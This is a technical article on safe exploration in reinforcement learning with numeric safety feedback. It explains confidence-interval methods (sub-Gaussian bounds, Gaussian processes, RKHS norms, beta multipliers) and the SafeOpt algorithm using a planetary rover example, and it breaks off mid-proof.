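# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with numeric safety feedback: confidence-bound methods and their assumptions

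## Learning which actions are safe while already acting

Safe exploration is the part of reinforcement learning concerned with the harm an agent does while it is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It learns about an action mostly by trying it. Common exploration rules pick some actions at random, or treat untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. These rules do little damage in a video game, but even one bad action may do unacceptable harm to a physical machine or a patient. Safe exploration methods therefore restrict which actions the agent may try, starting with the first.

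The standard example is a planetary rover that measures the slope of the ground as it drives and must never enter terrain that is too steep. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) models its rover on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb a slope of at most 30° and can travel 20 metres before an operator on Earth can send it new instructions. Such a rover can't be given a complete map of hazards in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) notes that a rover has no high-resolution images of the ground at launch, and that operators judge each position from data it collects after landing. A fully autonomous rover would have to make those judgements itself while driving.

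*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed safe exploration among five practical problems concerning accidents with machine-learning systems. In one example, a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can hard-code a rule against each hazard when there are few hazards and they know them all, but Amodei and colleagues argued that the list would be too long to write for an agent that runs a power grid.

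### States, actions and the safety function

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the usual model of an agent that moves through an environment. It has a set of states $s$ (for the rover, squares on a grid), a set of actions $a$ (drive up, down, left or right), and a transition function $f(s,a)$ that gives the next state. A reward function $r(s)$ gives the value of being in state $s$, such as the scientific interest of the rocks there. A *policy* $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. In the simplest version of the problem, $f$ is deterministic and the agent knows it, so the rover knows which square it will reach if it drives left, but it does not know whether that square is safe.

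Safety enters through a second unknown function. The *safety function* $g$ attaches a number to each state, or to each state and action together, and a state is safe when $g(s) \ge h$, where $h$ is a *threshold* that the designer fixes in advance. Larger values are safer by convention, so for the rover $g$ can be the slope with a minus sign. With a limit of 25°, which is where Turchetta and colleagues put it to stay clear of the rover's physical maximum, $h$ is then −25°. (They attach $g$ to the move between two neighbouring squares, since a rover may well be able to drive down a slope that it cannot climb.) The agent never sees $g$ itself. On visiting $s_t$ at time $t$ it receives

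$$y_t = g(s_t) + \omega_t,$$

where $\omega_t$ is noise that averages out to zero. This reading is the *numeric safety feedback*.

The full task, as Wachi and Sui set it out and as Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, still pose it, is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau} r(s_{t+\tau})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(s_{t+\tau}) \ge h \ \text{ for all } \tau \ge 0.$$

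The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward matters even when safety is the main concern, because without it a rover could solve the problem trivially by never moving. It would avoid steep slopes but collect no samples.

Some problems have no states to move through. For example, a physician choosing among patterns of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury can pick any pattern after any other. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) studies this case as a *bandit* problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees a noisy result. A single function measures both reward and safety. The learner looks for the option with the highest value and must never choose one whose value is below $h$.

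The rover has less freedom because it can only measure ground it has driven to. A safe square is useful only if the rover can reach it and leave it by safe paths. For example, a crater floor may be flat, and therefore safe by the slope criterion, but the rover may be unable to get back out. Methods for MDPs have to deal with this in addition to everything a bandit method deals with.

### Every step, or on average

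The constraint above applies to each step separately. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives everyday cases of the same form: a cap on a motor's torque, a minimum distance from an obstacle, a maximum dose at each administration of a drug. Much of the literature uses a different constraint. It gives each step a cost $c(s,a)$ and requires that the expected total over an episode (one run from start to finish) stay within a budget $d$:

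$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

An MDP with a constraint of either kind is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven common formulations and attributes the budget's popularity to its mathematical convenience. Total cost has the same structure as total reward, so an algorithm can optimise a weighted sum of the two.

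The two constraints permit very different behaviour. Suppose the budget is 1, and a policy incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 10 in the tenth. Its average cost is exactly 1, so it meets the budget constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a budget $d$, states explicitly that its constraint does not guarantee that any particular episode stays within $d$. Its theorem also limits only the expected cost. With probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of learning, every policy that the algorithm selects has an *expected* cost within the budget.

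For the constraint at every step, the corresponding guarantee is

$$\Pr\left[\,g(s_t) \ge h \ \text{ for all } t\,\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $\delta$, the *failure probability*, is an upper bound on the chance that the agent takes any unsafe step during the run. It generally cannot be zero, because the agent learns $g$ from noisy readings, which may by chance make an unsafe action look safe.

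Wachi, Shen and Sui use an inequality that relates expected cost to the probability of an unsafe step. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and each safe step a cost of 0, the expected total cost of an episode equals the expected number of unsafe steps, and the probability of at least one unsafe step can be no larger than that number. A budget of 0.01 therefore caps the chance of an accident at 1% per episode. But an agent that uses its whole budget in each of 1,000 training episodes will take ten unsafe steps on average. That may be acceptable for harms that add up slowly, like wear on a wheel, but not for a rover that cannot survive one bad slope. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, reject constraints that hold "on average" for this reason.

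Many CMDP algorithms come with a proof that covers only the policy they reach after learning has converged. Safe exploration needs a guarantee for the trials made during learning.

### Why some assumptions are unavoidable

No algorithm can meet the constraint at every step without prior information about the environment. Two short arguments prove this, and they are the reason for most of the assumptions in the field.

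Before the agent has any data, it has no grounds for judging one action safer than another. If it may enter only states that it has shown to be safe, it cannot move, and if it moves anyway, it may enter an unsafe state. Methods that learn which actions are safe while acting therefore start from a *safe seed*, a set of states, actions or policies that someone already knows to be safe. In practice, such a seed is often hard to obtain.

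The second argument applies once the agent has started. Suppose the agent has measured $g$ as often as it likes in the states of its safe seed, and let $s^*$ be a state it has never visited. If we change the true $g$ only at $s^*$, so that its value there falls below $h$, the altered function fits every reading just as well as the true one. The agent therefore cannot tell from its readings that $s^*$ is safe. Since $s^*$ could be any unvisited state, the agent can never leave its seed.

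The agent can break the deadlock by assuming *regularity*, meaning that nearby states have similar values of $g$. The simplest form is a Lipschitz constant $L$, which bounds how fast $g$ can change with distance: $|g(s)-g(s')| \le L\,d(s,s')$ for any two states a distance $d(s,s')$ apart. Suppose the rover stands on ground with a slope of exactly 15°, the limit is 25°, and the slope can change by at most 2° per metre. The slope is 10° below the limit, so the rover can infer that all the ground within 5 metres is safe without visiting it. Other methods assume smoothness through a statistical model of $g$, but every method needs some assumption that relates the values of $g$ at different states. The agent cannot fully check this assumption from its own data, since the altered function in the argument above also fits the data.

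How much a method must assume depends on how ambitious its goal is. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes its theoretical result as a fundamental negative one for safe exploration. It concludes that familiar goals for a learning agent are unsuitable in environments where the agent's destruction always remains possible, and that researchers need to specify what they are trying to achieve. The methods in this literature have the modest goal of exploring only what can be reached from the seed by safe steps, even though the rest might be more rewarding.

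### What a number gives that a label does not

The rover in the last example could certify 5 metres of ground as safe because its sensor had measured a slope 10° below the limit. If the sensor had returned only the word "safe", the slope could have been 15° or 24.9°. Because a safe label allows for a margin of zero, the Lipschitz bound could not then have certified any neighbouring ground.

Stronger assumptions about the shape of $g$ reduce this disadvantage without removing it. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) illustrates this with a state that is a single number and a safety function that the learner knows to be linear. In one panel, the learner has error-free labels for a cluster of safe states and a cluster of unsafe states, and the boundary could lie anywhere between them. In the other, it has noisy numeric measurements and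 can fit a line through them, which leaves only a narrow band around the boundary uncertain at 95% confidence. Similarly, a rover on steadily steepening ground that measures a slope of 5° at the start and 10° after 10 metres can estimate that the slope will reach 25° at about 40 metres, with some error from noise. Two "safe" labels at the same points would be consistent with a boundary anywhere beyond 10 metres.

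Labels still have the practical advantage that people can supply them. The owner of a cleaning robot can say that rolling off the staircase is unsafe, but would struggle to say how unsafe it is as a number. SABRE, an algorithm by Bennett and colleagues, uses such labels. Between episodes it queries a person, or another source of correct labels, about actions in states the agent has already seen, so the agent can learn that an action is unsafe without taking it. Instead of a margin, SABRE assumes that the true safety function belongs to a known class of candidates, that one policy is known to be always safe, and that an available learning algorithm can optimise any reward. LoBiSaRL, by Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, instead assumes that the probability of a "safe" label depends on a weighted sum of known features that change smoothly from state to state, and that a known conservative policy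 keeps each step's movement small.

Both algorithms thus rely on knowledge the designer must have beforehand in place of information from the feedback. This suits some applications better than others. A slope sensor, for example, already gives numbers, so discarding them would be wasteful.

### Measure, bound, certify

Methods that use numeric feedback differ in their statistics and in how much of the environment they assume is known, but most use the same basic loop.

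The agent first goes to a state already known to be safe and takes a noisy reading of $g$. It usually picks a state near the edge of the known safe region where its uncertainty is large, because a reading there is most likely to add new states to the region.

It then uses all its readings so far to compute a *confidence interval* for each state $s$, with lower end $l_t(s)$ and upper end $u_t(s)$. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they contain the true $g(s)$ for every state at every time in the run.

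Last, it certifies. A new state $s$ qualifies when some state $s'$ that is already certified satisfies

$$l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h,$$

which means that $s$ would be safe even if $g(s')$ were as low as the data allow and then fell as fast as $L$ permits on the way to $s$. In an MDP the agent must also be able to reach $s$ and return from it. The states that pass form the *certified safe set*, and the agent goes nowhere else.

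Suppose the rover on the 15° slope has only a noisy estimate of the steepness, accurate to within 3°. It must allow for a slope of 18°, which leaves 7° to spare, so it can certify only 3.5 metres of ground instead of 5. More readings at the same spot might narrow the error to 1°, which would extend the certified distance to 4.5 metres. The rover can then drive to the edge of that ground and measure again.

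The safety proof is by induction over the iterations of the loop. The seed is safe by assumption. If $L$ is correct and every interval contains the true value, each state the agent adds is also safe. With a correct $L$, the agent can therefore take an unsafe step only if some interval is wrong, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The intervals must all hold at once, including for states the agent has not visited and at times not fixed in advance, so an ordinary 95% interval for a single measurement is much too weak.

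## How noisy measurements become confidence intervals

In the simplest case, the rover stops at a single state $s$ and takes a fixed number $n$ of readings, each equal to $g(s)$ plus noise. It estimates $g(s)$ by the average reading, $\bar y_n$. How far this average can be from $g(s)$ depends on how often the sensor makes large errors, so the rover needs an assumption about the noise.

Most of these methods assume *sub-Gaussian* noise, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, give the usual definition. The noise $\omega_t$ is $R$-sub-Gaussian if, for every real number $z$,

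$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{z\omega_t}\mid \text{past}\right] \le e^{z^2R^2/2},$$

where the past includes all earlier readings and the choice of the current state. The constant $R$ has the same units as $g$ and plays the part of a standard deviation. Normal noise with standard deviation $R$ meets the definition, and so does any noise that averages zero and always stays between $-R$ and $R$. A sensor that now and then returns a wildly wrong value may not meet it for any useful $R$.

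The exponential makes sums easy to handle. Applying the definition $n$ times shows that the sum $S_n$ of the noise terms satisfies $\mathbb{E}[e^{zS_n}] \le e^{nz^2R^2/2}$. Markov's inequality, with the best choice of $z$, then limits the probability that the average error exceeds $\varepsilon$ to $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2R^2}$. Errors can go in either direction, which doubles this probability. If we set the total equal to $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$

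$$|\bar y_n - g(s)| \le R\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For $R = 0.1$, 100 readings and $\delta = 0.01$, the half-width of the interval is about 0.033.

If each interval on a map with 1,000 states has a 1% chance of being wrong, about ten of them could be wrong, and one may be enough to send the rover down a cliff. The probability of at least one failure is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, a result called the *union bound*. To keep that sum at or below $\delta$, each interval may fail with probability only $\delta/1000$, which changes $\ln(2/\delta)$ to $\ln(2000/\delta)$ and raises the half-width to about 0.049. Each interval is only about 50% wider, even though its allowed failure probability is a thousand times smaller, because the number of states enters through a logarithm.

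### When the agent chooses its own data

Both formulas assume that $n$ was fixed before the first reading. A learning agent instead uses its readings to decide whether to measure again or move on, which can bias the result even if every reading is unbiased.

For example, suppose the noise is $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal probability, and the rover takes a second reading only if the first came out low. Half the time it stops after one reading with an error of $+0.1$. Otherwise it averages an error of $-0.1$ with a second error, and ends at $0$ or $-0.1$. The average error is $+0.025$, so on average the rover overestimates how safe the ground is. Intervals built for a fixed $n$ are also more likely to miss $g(s)$ at least once the longer the agent keeps measuring. If it kept measuring forever, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that a miss would be certain, however small $\delta$ was.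 *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) likewise notes that the confidence regions of classical regression stop being valid when the inputs are no longer fixed in advance.

The agent needs a *time-uniform* interval, one that holds at every $n$ simultaneously. Another union bound is one way to get it. Since $\sum 1/n^2 = \pi^2/6$, the agent can allow the interval after $n$ readings a failure probability of $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ times the state's share, and the total stays within $\delta$. In the example, this gives a half-width of 0.066.

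A different argument gives a narrower interval. Define

$$M_n(z) = \exp\left(zS_n - \tfrac{1}{2}nz^2R^2\right).$$

This quantity starts at 1, is never negative, and by the sub-Gaussian assumption its expected next value is never above its current value. Mathematicians call such a process a *supermartingale*. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and has no favourable bets available. Such a gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 coins, no matter when he decides to stop. This is *Ville's inequality*, which Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, write as

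$$\Pr\left[\text{there is a } t \text{ with } M_t \ge 1/\delta\right] \le \delta.$$

The inequality covers all times at no extra charge. What remains is the choice of $z$, since the best value depends on $n$. The *method of mixtures* averages $M_n(z)$ over many values of $z$, weighted by a normal distribution, and the average is again a supermartingale. For one state the integral works out to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n/\lambda}}\exp\left(\frac{S_n^2}{2R^2(n+\lambda)}\right),$$

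where the positive constant $\lambda$ controls the spread of the weights. Applying Ville's inequality, with $\delta/N$ for each of $N$ states, gives an interval that holds for every state and every $n$:

$$|\bar y_n - g(s)| \le \frac{R\sqrt{n+\lambda}}{n}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{N\sqrt{1+n/\lambda}}{\delta}\right)}.$$

With $N = 1000$ and $\lambda = 1$, the half-width after 100 readings is about 0.053. The bound contains $S_n^2$, so it already covers both directions without the extra factor of 2, which would give 0.054. Being able to check the data at any time therefore widens the interval by less than a tenth.

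### Learning about states the agent has not visited

The rover would still need 100,000 readings to cover its map this way, and it would have to visit every state to take them.

A linear model is the most direct way to let readings at one state narrow the intervals at others. Suppose the designer can describe each state by a list $\phi(s)$ of $d$ known numbers, its features, and $g(s) = \theta^\top\phi(s)$ for some unknown vector $\theta$ of length at most $S$. The agent estimates $\theta$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small pull towards zero:

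$$\hat\theta_t = (V_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^t \phi(s_i)\,y_i, \qquad V_t = \sum_{i=1}^t\phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top.$$

The supermartingale argument works for vectors too. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, used it to build a confidence region for $\theta$, which has the shape of an ellipsoid around the estimate:

$$(\theta-\hat\theta_t)^\top(V_t+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta_t) \le r_t^2, \qquad r_t = R\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det(I+V_t/\lambda)}}{\delta}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S.$$

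With probability at least $1-\delta$ the true $\theta$ lies in this region at every time $t$. The first part of $r_t$ accounts for noise and the second for the pull towards zero. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the agent has measured often and wide in the others. Projecting it onto the features of a state gives the interval for that state:

$$g(s) \in \hat\theta_t^\top\phi(s) \pm r_t\sqrt{\phi(s)^\top(V_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(s)}.$$

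The radius now depends on the number of features, $d$, instead of the number of states, because one statement about $\theta$ covers all states, even infinitely many. *Residual Bootstrap Exploration for Stochastic Linear Bandit* (2022) uses a simplified radius whose noise part grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d\ln t}$.

Suppose $g$ is a straight line in the position $x$, with features $(1,x)$, $S = 1$, $R = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The rover takes 50 readings at $x=0$ and 50 at $x=0.5$. The half-width is 0.085 at both measured points, 0.19 at $x=1$ and 0.42 at $x=2$. The rover has never been to $x=1$ or $x=2$, and its intervals there are correct only if $g$ really is a straight line.

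### Gaussian processes

Terrain is rarely a straight line. A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a more flexible model, a probability distribution over functions under which the values of $g$ at any finite set of states have a joint normal distribution. Before any data its mean is usually zero, after the designer has subtracted a guess at the typical value. Its *kernel* $k(s,s')$ gives the covariance between the values at two states. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

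$$k(s,s') = \exp\left(-\frac{d(s,s')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

in which the *length scale* $\ell$ sets the distance over which values stay related. The Matérn kernels have an additional parameter $\nu$ and allow rougher functions when $\nu$ is small.

After $t$ readings the model has an updated, or *posterior*, mean and variance at every state:

$$\mu_t(s) = k_t(s)^\top(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y_{1:t},$$
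$$\sigma_t^2(s) = k(s,s)-k_t(s)^\top(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(s).$$

Here $y_{1:t}$ is the list of readings, $k_t(s)$ lists the covariances between $s$ and the measured states, and $K_t$ is the matrix of covariances among the measured states. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, in which measurements at states related to $s$ count most. The variance starts at $k(s,s)$ and falls as the agent measures states related to $s$. It depends on where the agent measured but not on the values it observed. $\lambda$ is the assumed noise variance, also called the *regularisation* because a larger $\lambda$ stops the mean from following every reading closely.

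With the squared exponential kernel and $\lambda = 0.01$, a single reading reduces the standard deviation at the measured state from 1 to 0.10. The standard deviation is still 0.80 one length scale away and 0.99 two length scales away, where the reading gives the agent almost no information.

The confidence interval is

$$\mu_t(s)\pm\beta_t\,\sigma_t(s),$$

and its ends are the bounds $l_t(s)$ and $u_t(s)$ that the agent uses for certification. The rest of the theory concerns the multiplier $\beta_t$.

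### Why the posterior is not yet a guarantee

If $g$ is a random draw from the same GP that the agent uses, then $\beta = 2.58$ gives a 99% confidence interval for one state at one time, because a normal distribution has 99% of its probability within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean. The 99% is an average over all the functions that could have been drawn.

The rover, however, drives on one particular piece of ground. Suppose the model gives a state's safety value a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the true value is $-3$. The agent takes one reading with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and the model uses the correct noise level. The posterior mean is half the reading, so it averages $-1.5$, and the 99% interval extends 1.82 on either side. That interval misses the true value in 26% of repetitions. If the true value were $-5$, it would miss in 91%. Such values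 are rare under the prior, so the average miss rate over all values is still 1%, but a rover whose terrain contains one faces the higher rate there. The error is also in the dangerous direction, because the prior pulls the estimate for an unusually steep slope towards the typical slope, making it look safer than it is. More readings at the same state would remove the problem there, but the agent has to certify a state as safe before it can take them.

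*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) uses the two union bounds above for the case where the function really is drawn from the GP. With $N$ states, the multiplier is $\sqrt{2\ln(N\pi^2t^2/6\delta)}$, about 6.5 for 1,000 states, $t=100$ and $\delta=0.01$. A guarantee for an agent on fixed terrain must instead hold for every function in some class, with the noise as the only source of randomness. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) stresses that safe exploration needs this second, *frequentist* kind of bound. The GP formulas stay the same, but they now serve only to compute an estimate and a measure of distance from the data.

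### The RKHS norm

The class of functions comes from the kernel. Take bumps of the form $k(\cdot,x_i)$, centred at any states $x_i$, and add them up with any weights $\alpha_i$. These sums, together with their limits, form the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) of the kernel. The size of a function in this space is its *RKHS norm*, given for a finite sum by

$$\|g\|_k^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

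The norm is large for functions that take large values or change quickly compared with the kernel's length scale. With the squared exponential kernel, a single bump of height 2 has norm 2. A function that falls from $+2$ to $-2$ has norm at least 4.5 if it does so over one length scale, and at least 40 over a tenth of that distance. The theorems assume that the designer knows a number $B$ with $\|g\|_k\le B$. If $B$ is too small, the interval can fail to contain $g$, and the safety proof no longer applies.

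A norm bound also limits how much $g$ can differ between two states:

$$|g(s)-g(s')| \le B\,d_k(s,s'), \qquad d_k(s,s')^2 = k(s,s)+k(s',s')-2k(s,s').$$

This has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, with $B$ in place of $L$ and a distance defined by the kernel, so it can replace the Lipschitz condition in the rule for certifying new states.

Srinivas and colleagues note that a random draw from a GP almost surely has an infinite norm in the RKHS of the same kernel, because draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS. Proofs that treat $g$ as a GP draw therefore do not carry over to the setting where $g$ is in the RKHS, or vice versa.

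### The multiplier β

If a function has norm at most $B$, the error of the posterior mean has two sources. The mean is pulled towards zero where data are scarce, which causes an error of at most $B\sigma_t(s)$ even with a perfect sensor. Noise in the readings causes the rest of the error. A multiplier for fixed functions therefore typically contains a term for $B$ and a term for the noise.

Srinivas and colleagues proved the earliest bound of this type. In the notation used here their multiplier is

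$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)}.$$

It requires noise that never exceeds a known limit $R$, and regularisation $\lambda = R^2$. The new quantity $\gamma_t$ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that any $t$ readings could reduce the uncertainty about $g$:

$$\gamma_t = \max_{s_1,\dots,s_t}\ \tfrac12\ln\det\left(I+K_t/\lambda\right).$$

For $\lambda = 1$ and $k(s,s)=1$, a hundred readings at one state give an information gain of $\tfrac12\ln 101$, about 2.3. One reading at each of a hundred uncorrelated states gives $50\ln 2$, about 35. The maximum gain therefore depends on how many nearly uncorrelated states fit in the domain, which depends on the kernel. Srinivas and colleagues showed that after $t$ readings the maximum grows no faster than $d\ln t$ for linear functions of $d$ features and $(\ln t)^{d+1}$ for the squared exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions. For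 Matérn kernels their bound grows as a power of $t$. Finding the exact maximum is computationally hard, but always measuring the most uncertain state achieves at least $1-1/e$ of it. Dividing the resulting gain by $1-1/e$ gives a usable upper bound.

The constant 300 and the cubed logarithm make the first formula very large. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the bound "quite loose". Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced it with

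$$\beta_t = B+R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\right)},$$

which holds for any $R$-sub-Gaussian noise, at every state and every time up to $T$, the length of the run. For $B=2$, $R=0.1$, $\gamma=20$ and $\delta=0.01$, the multiplier is about 2.72, of which $B$ supplies 2. In this example a better sensor could therefore reduce $\beta$ by at most a quarter, while a smaller justified value of $B$ would reduce it much more.

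Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem sets the regularisation to $\lambda = 1+2/T$, and the 1 under the square root accounts for the small excess over 1. This value does not depend on the sensor's actual noise. Most GP software expects the real noise variance instead, but using it violates the theorem's conditions. Chowdhury and Gopalan did this in their own simulations, where they set $\lambda = R^2$.

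A third formula avoids both the fixed regularisation and the information gain:

$$\beta_t = B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+K_t/\lambda\right)+2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The determinant-based bound holds for any $\lambda>0$ that the designer fixes in advance. It extends the linear confidence ellipsoid to GPs, since a GP with a given kernel is a linear model with a possibly infinite list of features. Abbasi-Yadkori derived the underlying inequality in his doctoral thesis. Whitehouse and colleagues, who gave a simpler proof, remark that work on kernel methods had largely overlooked it. The determinant measures the information in the readings the agent took, and the agent can calculate it directly from its data. In contrast, $\gamma_t$ allows for the most informative readings the agent could have taken.

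### How the regularisation changes the interval

The multipliers are not comparable on their own, because $\lambda$ also changes $\sigma_t(s)$. The table gives an example with a squared exponential kernel, $B=2$, $R=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, where the agent has taken 100 readings at a single state. The first two rows use $\gamma = 20$, and the second also uses $T=100$.

| Bound | $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Half-width at the measured state | Half-width a tenth of a length scale away |
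|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | 0.01 | about 2,170 | 22 | 217 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1.02 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Determinant form | 1 | 2.37 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Determinant form | 0.01 | 6.29 | 0.063 | 0.63 |

The interval of $\pm22$ in the first row is useless in practice, because a norm of at most 2 already implies that $g$ lies between $-2$ and $2$. An agent using this bound would never leave its seed.

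The last two rows use the same theorem and the same data. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 more than doubles $\beta$, but it makes the interval at the measured state nearly four times narrower, close to the 0.053 that the direct average gave for 1,000 states. A short distance away, the larger $\lambda$ gives the narrower interval. Which value is better depends on how the agent decides that new states are safe. The smaller $\lambda$ helps an agent that extrapolates from measured states with a known Lipschitz constant, because that agent benefits from precision at those states, but a larger $\lambda$ may be better for an agent that relies on the GP interval at the new state itself.

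Whitehouse and colleagues found that $\lambda$ also affects learning speed. They studied GP-UCB, an algorithm without safety constraints that always tries the option with the highest upper bound. They proved that its average loss per step goes to zero for all the Matérn kernels they considered if $\lambda$ increases with the length of the run, at a rate that depends on the kernel. Earlier proofs had failed for many of these kernels. They doubt that this approach can yield much more improvement, and cite a proof by Tor Lattimore that no bound of this kind can have a generally better dependence on the information gain.

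### What recent safe-exploration methods use

For a long time, the theory had little effect on practical systems. Fiedler and colleagues examined SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues' algorithm for safe bandit problems, and its descendants. As far as they could tell, every implementation had replaced the proved multiplier with a rule of thumb. Their own version, Real-β-SafeOpt, computes $\beta_t$ from a determinant of the kind above. They report that the resulting intervals are often not much wider than those from rules of thumb, so the looseness of the older formulas accounts for much of the earlier reluctance to use proved bounds.

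*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) also uses the determinant form, but estimates $B$ from data instead of fixing a guess. Its algorithm intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones for the same state. It can do this because the bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the true value must lie in every interval. The lower bound at a state therefore never falls after an unlucky reading. The paper's printed formula for $\beta_t$ corresponds to $\lambda = R$, but its formula for the posterior uses $\lambda = R^2$. In the table's example, combining the two would give a half-width of 0.033 at the measured state, where the theorem requires 0.063.

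The newer papers thus tightened the intervals mainly by adopting an inequality more than a decade old. Bandit researchers have gone further in some ways. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a bound that weights each reading by its noise variance and does not depend explicitly on the number of features, which is infinite for many kernels. Such an interval could help a rover whose sensor is precise on rock and erratic on sand, because the other bounds must use the worst noise level everywhere.

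Another recent extension gives up some tightness to allow noise that isn't sub-Gaussian, such as radar readings with occasional extreme values. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, assume that the designer can draw samples from the noise distribution. Before each step their algorithm draws many samples and takes the largest absolute value as a bound $\bar\varepsilon_t$ on the next error. The multiplier becomes

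$$\beta_t = B+\sqrt{\frac{q_t}{\lambda}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^t\bar\varepsilon_i^{\,2}},$$

where $q_t$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K_t(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and is always below 1, and $\lambda$ is at most 1.

This formula allows for the possibility that all the errors shift the estimate in the same direction, which makes repeated measurement much less useful. If every $\bar\varepsilon_i$ is 0.3 and the agent measures one state $n$ times, the noise part of the half-width is $0.3n/(n+\lambda)$, which never shrinks towards zero, whereas under the sub-Gaussian bounds it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The guarantee is also weaker over a long run, because it limits the probability of a wrong interval at each step separately, while the other bounds limit the probability that any interval is ever wrong.

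## Expanding a safe set when any certified option can be tried

Once the agent has valid intervals, it must decide which options to certify and which certified option to measure next. SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues designed for the bandit problem, makes both decisions, and many later methods modify it. The options $x$ form a finite set, and $g$ is both the reward and the safety function. The designer supplies a kernel, a Lipschitz constant $L$, the threshold $h$ and a safe seed $S_0$.

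### One round of SafeOpt

Each round starts with the intervals. Before the agent has any readings, the algorithm gives every seed option the interval $[h,\infty)$, because the designer knows that its value is at least $h$. Every other option gets the whole real line. In round $t$ the algorithm computes the GP interval from the readings so far and intersects it with the previous interval:

$$C_t(x)=C_{t-1}(x)\cap\left[\mu_{t-1}(x)\pm\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\right].$$

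The ends of $C_t(x)$ are the bounds $l_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$. As before, intersecting the intervals means that the lower bound never falls.

The algorithm then updates the certified safe set:

$$S_t=\left\{x' : l_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h \ \text{ for some } x\in S_{t-1}\right\}.$$

Within $S_t$, it looks for options that are worth measuring. A *potential maximiser* is an option that could still be the best one in the set, which means that its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in $S_t$. If one option is worth at least 3 and another at most 2.5, the other can't be the best. A *potential expander* is an option $x$ in $S_t$ for which some $x'$ outside $S_t$ satisfies

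$$u_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h.$$

In other words, a new option would qualify if $g(x)$ turned out to be as high as the data allow.

Finally, the algorithm measures whichever potential maximiser or expander has the widest confidence interval and adds the reading to the GP.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which measures whichever certified option has the highest upper bound. They drew 100 functions from a GP on a 50 × 50 grid and ran both algorithms for 100 rounds from each of 100 random seeds per function. On average, the best option that Safe-UCB had tried was worse than SafeOpt's. Safe-UCB sometimes skipped options at the edge of the certified set because their values were only just above the threshold, so it never found the better options beyond them.

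### Why every trial is safe

The earlier induction argument also applies to the intersected intervals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every GP interval contains the true value of $g$ in every round. In that case, since the starting intervals also contain the true values, every intersection $C_t(x)$ does too, by induction. Therefore $l_t(x)\le g(x)$ for every option in every round.

Now take any option $x'$ in $S_t$. Some $x$ in $S_{t-1}$ certified it, so

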